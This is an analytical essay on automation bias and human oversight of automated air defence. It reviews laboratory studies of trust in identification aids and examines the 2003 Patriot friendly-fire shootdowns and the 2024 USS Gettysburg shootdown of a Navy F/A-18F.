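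Long, uneventful watches make checking harder. In a British experiment in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Real crews can go much longer without noticing a failure. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew never intervened, and the ship ran aground.

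People seem more likely to miss failures of a reliable automated system when they have other work to do. In the experiments Lee and See compare, people with no other task detected almost all of the failures, but those who also had other duties missed many. Researchers repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, to check whether inexperience or an unrealistically high failure rate explained the misses, and got the same results.

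Choosing operators who are suspicious by temperament may not prevent them from trusting a machine too much. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See call this result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. Other explanations are possible, but given this result the scale looks useless for selecting a Patriot crew.

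Giving operators some of the work back has shown more promise. In a flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Some took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, and afterwards they were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures. An air defence crew could similarly classify tracks by hand during quiet periods, although nobody knows how long the benefit would last.

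Poor monitoring can be rational. Lee and See mention a theory that operators check a system as often as the effort of checking and the probability of failure justify. If the system almost never fails and the crew has other urgent work, frequent checks may waste effort. With a weapon, however, the crew does the work of checking, while an undetected failure endangers a friendly pilot. The crew may therefore check at a rate that seems sensible to them but is much too low to protect the pilot.

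Horowitz and colleagues also warn that the skills of people who only monitor a machine may decline, or that these people may not understand the automation well enough to take over correctly. They cite the 2009 crash of Air France 447, which killed everyone on board. The pilots had manual control but misunderstood how the aircraft's automated systems would respond.

Operators can lose awareness of what a system is doing even while they keep their skills. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable when the move to computers took him away from both. If an air defence operator's software hides the raw radar data behind a symbol, he has nothing to check the symbol's label against.

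### Experiments with friend-or-foe aids

Laboratory participants sometimes trust machines too little. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) report three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students had to detect something in a picture and could use advice from a human or an automated aid, but they were biased towards relying on themselves.

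According to Lee and See, the students said they preferred automated aids but were more likely to ignore them than human ones. People who expect a machine to be perfect may give up on it as soon as it makes a mistake. Surveys of trust need careful interpretation, since people may not behave as their answers suggest.

Kogler (2003) tested a simulated identification aid with soldiers firing live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers shot at pop-up targets with M16 rifles that had the aid attached. Each scenario contained ten enemies and five friends, who differed only in their camouflage pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, with the darkest pair approaching conditions at dusk. The aid was correct either always or 60 percent of the time.

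Both the aid's reliability and the darkness of the goggles significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at. The aid's effect on this number also depended on how well the soldiers could see. Neither factor significantly affected how many enemies they missed. The aid made no practical difference to the soldiers' reaction time, although Kogler had expected it to slow them down.

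An aid that is right only 60 percent of the time can offer little help. Suppose that it is equally reliable for friends and enemies, and that a soldier encounters five friends and ten enemies. The aid labels three of the friends correctly, but it also labels four of the enemies as friends, so four of its seven "friend" labels are wrong. A soldier with no other information should still hold fire on a "friend" label if hitting a friend is more than 4/3 as bad as missing an enemy, even though the target is more likely to be an enemy.

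With the same mix of targets, the "friend" label is right more often than wrong once the aid is correct more than two-thirds of the time. This happens to be close to the reliability of about 70 percent at which earlier reviews had found that automation begins to help people. Monfort (2017) notes that finding in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, but he cautions against assuming that it holds for identifying vehicles, because the reviews averaged very different tasks. His caution is reasonable because the break-even point also depends on the mix of targets, and would be 50 percent with equal numbers of friends and enemies.

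A single reliability figure also doesn't show which mistakes the aid makes. In later work on augmented reality, which overlays computer markings on the user's view, Monfort and his colleagues found that an unreliable system harmed performance differently depending on its type of error. False alarms tend to make people slower to act on a warning, while missed threats tend to make them less willing to relax when there is no warning. Crews would therefore develop different habits with a weapon that often calls friends hostile than with one that often misses enemies, even if both had the same overall accuracy.

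Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people do better when they know how reliable an aid is. Their 24 participants identified targets in a simulation, with and without the aid. Like IFF, the aid recognised only friends with working transponders and labelled everything else "unknown". The experimenters varied the aid's reliability and disclosed it to half the participants.

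A soldier needs to know how reliable the word "unknown" is because that determines how strong the evidence of his own eyes must be before he fires. Suppose that hitting a friend and missing an enemy are equally bad. If 80 percent of "unknown" targets are enemies, he should fire when the likelihood ratio of what he sees, enemy to friend, is above 20/80, or 0.25. If only 60 percent are enemies, the threshold rises to 40/60, or about 0.67. A target with a ratio of 0.5 looks more like a friend than an enemy, yet he should fire at it in the first case and hold fire in the second.

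Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their willingness to fire more appropriately than those who did not. Participants' trust was correlated with how reliable they believed the aid to be and with how much they relied on it, but belief and reliance were not directly correlated. With 24 participants, this is weak evidence about how the three are linked. The finding that it helped to tell participants the aid's reliability is more useful because armed forces can act on it.

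In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) displayed the aid's reliability along with the target's identity during the task, rather than telling participants the reliability beforehand. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol combined identity and reliability than when the display showed them separately. This may be because people under time pressure read the target's identity and skip reliability information shown elsewhere.

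Telling soldiers how reliable a machine is can also mislead them once conditions change. Reliability that measured 80 percent in a test could fall to 20 percent when a friendly unit with old equipment moves into the area. A soldier who has learned to rely on the test figure might then be more dangerous than one who never received it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, some of whom received advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the description of the aid as highly competent also affected the results.

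Kahn and colleagues describe the same pattern in research on other technology, where people who know nothing about it can reject it and people who know a little can become overconfident. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course might leave operators at the most dangerous level of knowledge. But the participants were members of the public, and the experimenters did not randomly assign how much each one knew about AI. People who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so the experiment cannot show that more teaching would remove the bias.

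### When operators trust too little

Horowitz and colleagues describe experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people choosing between a human forecaster and an algorithm often preferred the human, even after seeing the algorithm perform better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after a mistake. A crew could therefore stop trusting a weapon after a single mistaken shootdown, even if the weapon makes fewer errors than they do.

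The best-known military evidence of distrust concerns drones. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed American ground controllers, who direct air strikes close to friendly troops. According to a summary by Horowitz and colleagues, the controllers tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board. Schneider and Macdonald argued that the controllers believed onboard pilots had more "skin in the game" and would therefore perform better, although there was no evidence that onboard pilots did.

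Other military personnel disputed these findings in 2018, arguing that troops in the field were learning to trust remotely piloted aircraft. Both claims may be true, because a controller can prefer a crewed aircraft when he has a choice and still readily call in a drone when he does not. A survey of preferences does not measure how often distrust made someone refuse a drone or delay a strike.

This survey is also imperfect evidence about autonomous weapons, because a person flies a remotely piloted drone and decides when it should fire. A controller who distrusts the drone may really distrust its distant pilot. The survey does suggest that troops on the ground care whether whoever is shooting near them shares their danger. Controllers might trust a machine that selects its own targets even less, since it shares none of that danger, but this is only a guess.

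Military training can also cause under-reliance. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, opens with an imagined attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. Following peacetime practice, the crew has set the ship's Aegis system to require an operator's permission before it engages. They have less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit, and they lose the ship. Montgomery argues that sailors learn in peacetime to put human judgment first, then must suddenly trust the machine in wartime if they are to survive.

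The story is fiction, and she chose the numbers so that permission would come too late. Her point about training is still sound, because trust changes slowly and peace can turn to war within minutes. A crew that has practised only with the machine held back has no record of the machine's performance to justify suddenly trusting it. In a crowded sky, holding the machine back could save a friendly aircraft, so the crew also has to practise deciding when to hold it back and when not to.

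### How far the laboratory resembles combat

There is little evidence from people who might use these weapons. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) searched for research on autonomous weapons published between 2013 and 2023 and selected 45 articles for close analysis. They classified more than half as position papers and only three as surveys, one of which measured the attitudes of the American public. They warn against both too much and too little trust, but the literature they reviewed shows little about how common either is among soldiers.

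Soldiers and civilians are difficult to compare, even in studies designed to compare them. *Leading the Convoy*, a study of how people choose a convoy route when a human and an automated adviser disagree, compared 126 students with 29 members of special operations forces. The students' average age was 19 and the soldiers' was 38, so a difference between the groups could come from age as easily as from military experience.

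Familiarity with automation may matter more than military service. Lee and See describe a comparison in which pilots, who use automation every day, trusted and relied on it more than students did. The self-reliance of the Cameron University students may therefore be a poor guide to how an experienced Patriot crew would behave. Monitoring failures seem more likely to occur in such a crew too, since experienced pilots also showed them.

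The largest difference between the experiments and real air defence is how often the machine fails. An aid that is correct 60 or 80 percent of the time makes several mistakes in an hour, and participants soon learn to expect them. An air defence operator may serve for years without seeing the system misidentify a friend in a way that leads to a launch. Operators therefore have far less chance to learn when the system is likely to fail, so experiments with error-prone aids probably understate how much people over-rely on a weapon that almost always works.

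Evidence from driving suggests that the danger of killing someone is not enough on its own to make real operators more careful than students. According to Kahn and colleagues, investigators found that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. American regulators later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. These drivers were risking their own lives, whereas an air defence crew that misidentifies a friendly aircraft mainly risks someone else's.

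Fear probably also changes which mistakes people make. The soldiers in Kogler's experiment fired real bullets, but the targets did not shoot back, so holding fire on a doubtful target put the soldiers in no danger. A soldier who expects to die if he hesitates will need less evidence before he fires. The number of friendly targets hit on a range is therefore weak evidence of how many friendly troops soldiers would hit in battle. The finding that the aid's reliability matters is more likely to hold there.

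Experiments also leave out most of the organisation around the operator. Lee and See caution that trust at work develops through procedures, colleagues and long experience, which a laboratory may not reproduce. Participants have no commander, unit reputation to protect or years of instruction about the machine. Patriot crews in 2003 had all of these, and they had been trained to trust the software.

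## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could run the system in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot; in automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight if they realise a mistake in time. Two soldiers control each battery's fire from a cabin on a truck. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, which compares their tracks and gives them orders.

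### A firing logic built for nuclear war

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk, but automatic mode was a much bigger change. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's firing rules came from. The engineer said the company had adapted them from Safeguard, the first American anti-ballistic missile system, deployed briefly in the 1970s. That remark is the only evidence for the claim, but Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, found it credible. The two systems also work alike, in that Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle once someone gave it permission to start.

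That made sense for a system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. There was hardly anything friendly to hit by mistake, and a warhead that got through could have destroyed a city. Under the decision rule for firing, both facts lower the threshold, so even weak evidence of an enemy would have justified a shot. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among returning fighters, helicopters and airliners. Many more of the objects there are friendly, and a missile that gets through usually does far less harm than a nuclear warhead would.

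Hawley calls Patriot's firing rules "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He also objects that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. The crew could let the process run or stop it, but had few chances to influence it along the way.

Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of using Patriot. Studies that Hawley worked on supported the argument that it should not be used against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the mode at all. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might have been useful in some Cold War attacks.

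Patriot's automatic mode came into use because short-range ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to direct each step of an engagement. The Army upgraded Patriot to engage these missiles from 1988, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports that crews had nearly hit friendly aircraft, but they shot none down, and according to Hawley the Army came home with unwarranted trust in the mode.

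Even Patriot's success against Scuds is disputed. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed that it had stopped up to 80 percent of them, but Congress's audit office later credited it with no more than four out of 47. A perfect record against Scuds would still have been a poor reason to trust Patriot near friendly aircraft, because it would not have shown that Patriot could tell a Scud from an aircraft.

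In 1992 Hawley was working at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, and reading the research on automation. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode, and he wrote a paper to persuade the people who developed the Patriot system and its training, without success. Over the following years, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training.

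### The Tornado

Patriot's job in the 2003 invasion was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A crew fired on a British Tornado under that exception.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest public account, summarising the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, late on 22 March in Britain, its pilot had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, received no reply and fired. The Patriot missile killed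 both airmen instantly.

The board found that the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make sense for a system that may have to fight anywhere, but in Kuwait they added false alarms while protecting the crew against weapons Iraq might not have had.

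An IFF reply should have corrected the mistake. Coalition aircraft could reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted, or Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working throughout, so the board placed the fault in the Tornado. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The battery's crew could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

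The board rejected press reports that the airmen had failed to switch on their IFF. Ground crew had checked the Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but airmen who believed their IFF was working had no reason to follow it.

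The soldiers also had little other information. The battery still lacked its communications equipment, and the board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, notes that the other Tornado in the pair had working IFF. An anti-radiation missile was unlikely to be flying alongside a British aircraft, so a crew who knew about the pair would have had good reason to overrule the computer.

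The board said the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that it had less than ten seconds. The board's figure deserves more weight because its members had statements from British and American witnesses and the aircraft's data recorder. A minute is enough time to question Patriot's classification of an aircraft, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The board believed that if this crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

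Waiting would have looked dangerous to the crew, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been aimed at their radar. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and the board blamed those rules for being too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled.

The board's summary does not give Patriot's operating mode, but it describes the crew deciding to engage and then launching. If that description is accurate, the Tornado was lost even though people made the decision to fire.

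Britain and the United States announced their findings on the same day in May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and cited Patriot's broad criteria and rules of engagement as well as the IFF failure. The two accounts agree on the facts, but only the British one identified much for the American side to fix.

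### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that he believed had targeted his aircraft. According to NBC News, the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board counted this as the third Patriot fratricide incident of the war and wrote that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. A pilot who expects a battery to shoot at him has a reason to shoot first, and the loss of the Tornado had just given coalition pilots grounds for that fear.

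After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders left batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted another check before each shot.

In *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) describes his time with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before and during the invasion. The battalion's radars repeatedly showed missiles that did not exist, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, a Raytheon employee ran into the command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot, and the soldiers told the reporters afterward that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

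On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from the Karbala area in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it protected. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

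The matching reports from the two batteries should have added less confidence than they did. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radars, and the same interference could have misled both batteries. Suppose a battery is 100 times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. Two independent reports would then give a likelihood ratio of 10,000, well above the threshold of about 4,556 that applies when both errors are equally bad. If both reports come from the same interference, the ratio stays at 100. The crews also had intelligence warnings of chemical attacks near Karbala, which would have made a real missile seem more likely than average.

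The tactical director at the battalion command post then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. White's father said, after speaking to Navy officials, that White saw two flashes through his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, but they reached him in under ten seconds.

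The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered the launch, which would mean that the director did intend to fire. The passage from the investigation that NBC News quotes fits Hawley's account better. According to that passage, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles then launched. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching that status, but the public summary did not explain how.

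Accounts differ on what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley believes that the track corresponded to no real object. In his account, the Patriot missile flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Which account is correct matters for preventing similar shootdowns. Riggs reports that a display the crew did not have time to read could have shown whether the track was moving at the speed of an aircraft. That would have helped only if the radar was following the aircraft itself. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators may never settle the question.

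Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down White's companion. Riggs's unnamed Army sources told him that the second F/A-18 also turned into a missile symbol and that the crew received orders to launch. The battery's officers waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot survived. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White, and it lost contact with the command post. Its crew had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system and held back. These details need some caution because the same sources told Riggs that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile, which contradicts the British inquiry.

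### What the Board and Hawley concluded

The Defense Science Board blamed the shootdowns on three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed badly, air defence systems shared too little information about the airspace, and Patriot's software, displays and operating rules relied too heavily on automation for the conditions in Iraq. The board noted that the first two problems extended well beyond Patriot. For the third, it recommended giving operators more control through changes to software, displays and training.

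The board also judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. It rated eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths. A simple ban on automatic mode would therefore have weakened that defence.

Hawley's explanation begins with how the Army had prepared its crews. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then commander of Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigation reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They concluded that designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

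Hawley wrote in 2007 that the crew's job had shifted over about 25 years from operating a weapon to supervising one, but the Army had kept training and testing crews as operators. Crews practised firing as a routine to get right, much as they practised setting up the equipment. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Personnel practices made matters worse by putting inexperienced people in key positions at both the batteries and the battalion command post.

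Hawley's best-known conclusion from this was that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew of a supervised autonomous weapon has the authority to stop it, but if they have learned only to follow its recommendations, the weapon will in practice behave like a fully autonomous one. By 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are so bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works.

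After the war, Hawley gave his 1992 paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. This is Hawley's own recollection, and hindsight makes warnings look more accurate. He claims more modestly that his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make but not when or how often, and his paper seems to have done that.

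### Weighing the explanations

The British board stated that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Transponder failure is a much weaker explanation for White's death. If Hawley is right that the system was following a false track, no reply from the F/A-18 could have corrected it, because Patriot was not tracking the F/A-18.

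Software is a better explanation, since both cases began when a computer displayed a missile that was not there. Better classification would probably have saved all three airmen. But Hawley wrote that the Army had assumed operators would catch Patriot's known classification errors and had never tested whether they could. The software and training explanations are therefore compatible, because the Army accepted imperfect software expecting crews to check it, and then taught them to trust it without question.

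Some evidence also counts against training as an explanation. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 belonged to the same battalion as the one that killed White, and its soldiers had presumably trained in much the same way. Riggs's sources said that it had more time because it was further to the rear. The forward battery's own crew held their fire the next day, having learned from the disaster a caution they had not learned in training. If these reports are accurate, short training left crews able to doubt the system, but likely to do so only when they had time to spare or a recent reason.

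Command failures contributed most clearly to the F/A-18 case. Under the standby practice, a single order both prepared the launchers and permitted them to fire, and the man who gave it meant only to prepare them. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director because he did not abort the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since he doubted that anyone involved knew an aircraft was there. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

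In his Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) argues against looking for one broken part. He applies a method by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics there, to the Tornado case. In this method, safety depends on each level of an organisation keeping the level below within safe limits, so an accident can happen even if every component works as designed. The launch against White, which McCarthy does not analyse, fits this description well. The launchers did what their settings required, and the director gave an order that would have been harmless in another mode.

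The approach also helps explain the Tornado shootdown, whose causes were related. The missing communications equipment deprived the Patriot crew of a wider view of the sky, and the British board thought it might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. A planner who treated those two failures as independent would have underestimated the risk.

Hawley's account is the most useful of the explanations for deciding which of the contributing causes an army should fix first. Fixing the Tornado's power supply would have protected one aircraft. Teaching crews that Patriot could be wrong, and giving them the time and information to check it, might have prevented both shootdowns and would also help with faults nobody has discovered yet. However, the evidence doesn't show that better training alone would have been enough in the seconds before White's death.

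### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The Army later replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. A crew can therefore ready its launchers without also permitting them to fire, which should prevent a repeat of the director's mistake. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the setting as a step back from fully automated engagement.

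The RAF changed its procedures too. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange a test IFF signal with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. Either step could have alerted the Tornado's crew to an IFF failure.

Other American reforms were meant to give crews more help. The Army tested a new coordination centre at the battalion command post, similar to a warship's combat information centre, because two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. It also rewrote Patriot's software. A unit trained until the summer of 2006 for the main test of these changes. Hawley's team observed the test and found that fratricides and the conditions leading to them were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the training standard did not fully prepare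 operators for the demands of the new software. Those who requested its release to units mostly ignored these problems.

Training improved more slowly than equipment. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course in which experts coached crews through repeated practice on realistic problems. The course went well, and units could then buy the training equipment. But according to Armed Forces Journal, the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Soldiers also changed jobs too often to gain the several years of experience that research suggests they need. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester reached a similar conclusion about training after a later test.

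Hawley credited the Army with accepting by 2017 that Patriot was not always right. It had increased oversight of decisions to fire, added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught soldiers to question the system's classifications. But courses and unit training were not much longer than before, and crews still left their posts before becoming truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. This is his most worrying finding, because a crew that catches only the errors it has rehearsed gives little protection against new ones.

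Patriot's history still affects how people interpret new accidents. After the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a consensus that a Patriot was responsible, even though anonymous sources had already blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

Australia has tried to apply the lessons of 2003 to NASAMS, an automated air defence system that its army was preparing to introduce. The Cove recommends matching the classification criteria to the local threat, tightening the rules for isolated batteries and teaching crews when to reject the computer's recommendation. It also argues that the army's normal career system would probably not work for NASAMS, because soldiers would need to stay in the same job much longer to become expert.

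## What a human decision to fire adds, and what it does not

Requiring a person to decide on each launch is one obvious response to the Patriot shootdowns, but it does not always prevent friendly fire. On 22 December 2024, the captain of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to engage two objects that his crew had mistaken for cruise missiles. Both were American F/A-18F fighters returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's first missile destroyed one jet, and its second narrowly missed the other.

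The Navy released its investigation almost a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the findings in one paragraph. The Navy heavily redacted the full 152-page report, and most of the public detail comes from journalists who read what remained.

### The night of the shootdown

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the Truman's strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. Gettysburg had little practice working with the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. The Navy had also cut a ten-day joint exercise before the deployment to two days because it was short of refuelling ships.

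On the evening of 21 December, the Truman launched its first strikes on Yemen. Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning them, and the sailors in its combat information centre, where the crew tracks and engages targets, did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The captain later told investigators that this had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns, as Air Force Times reported.

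The threat was real. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an American official who said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air.

Several things then went wrong as the defending jets came back to land. A new watch took over in the combat information centre. The crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar because Gettysburg's helicopter was landing. The radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar, and the cruiser's IFF system was malfunctioning. The incoming operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the returning fighters appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Observers on Gettysburg also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, an unknown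 object flying towards the carrier would almost certainly have been hostile.

Gettysburg fired its first missile at about 11:25 p.m. GMT, early on 22 December local time, at a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's two crew members assumed the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just in time. The cruiser fired at a second jet 92 seconds after the first shot, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The second crew were ready to eject but stayed in the jet when they saw the missile's motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg had begun to target a third fighter when someone on board shouted "abort".

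People elsewhere in the strike group had noticed the mistake by then. A military lawyer on the group's staff saw friendly markings on a track that the group had labelled a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain, the officer who could have intervened on the admiral's behalf, took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. He would have had to act more than three times as fast to prevent the second launch.

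### Machine faults and human faults

Gettysburg's IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of symptoms, including out-of-date replies on the display and missing Mode 5 replies. Link 16 was also unreliable and had been down for about three hours that evening. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected the whole fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the cruiser's air defence system.

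The Aviationist also states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. That is hard to reconcile with its account of the IFF fault, unless it means the missiles and launchers worked as designed.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the software faults in more detail before the Navy published anything. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he wrote that three kinds of message were getting stuck inside the ship's combat system: IFF replies, the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the sailors who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. The investigation supports his claims about the first two. He relies on unnamed sources for his most serious charge, that the ship received rushed software with major faults that nobody had disclosed to the crew.

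Eyer's article also describes an automatic safeguard that can block a human decision to fire. Before every launch, Gettysburg's missile system interrogates the target, and it will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. But the crew depended on the same reply, so when it failed to get through, they lost their best evidence that the jet was friendly and the system had no basis for blocking the launch.

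The human failures began with what the crew did about the IFF fault. Some of the sailors knew that the system was unreliable, but they did not properly report it, so the new watch treated a missing reply as if the equipment worked. This matters a great deal to the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example, enemies never answered and 5 percent of friends failed to, which gave silence a likelihood ratio of 20. Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the ship's own equipment loses the reply. The probability of silence from a friend becomes

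0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

and the likelihood ratio falls to 1 / 0.24, or about 4. If the ship's equipment is completely dead, the ratio is 1 and silence says nothing about who is out there. The percentages are invented, but the effect is not: a crew that doesn't know about a fault in its own equipment will overrate the evidence against a friend.

Some people did have better evidence. According to Eyer, one operator on Gettysburg had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, another operator labelled it an incoming missile. A third recognised it from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the system did not pass the report on. A woman on the carrier announced over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently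 enough for anyone to act.

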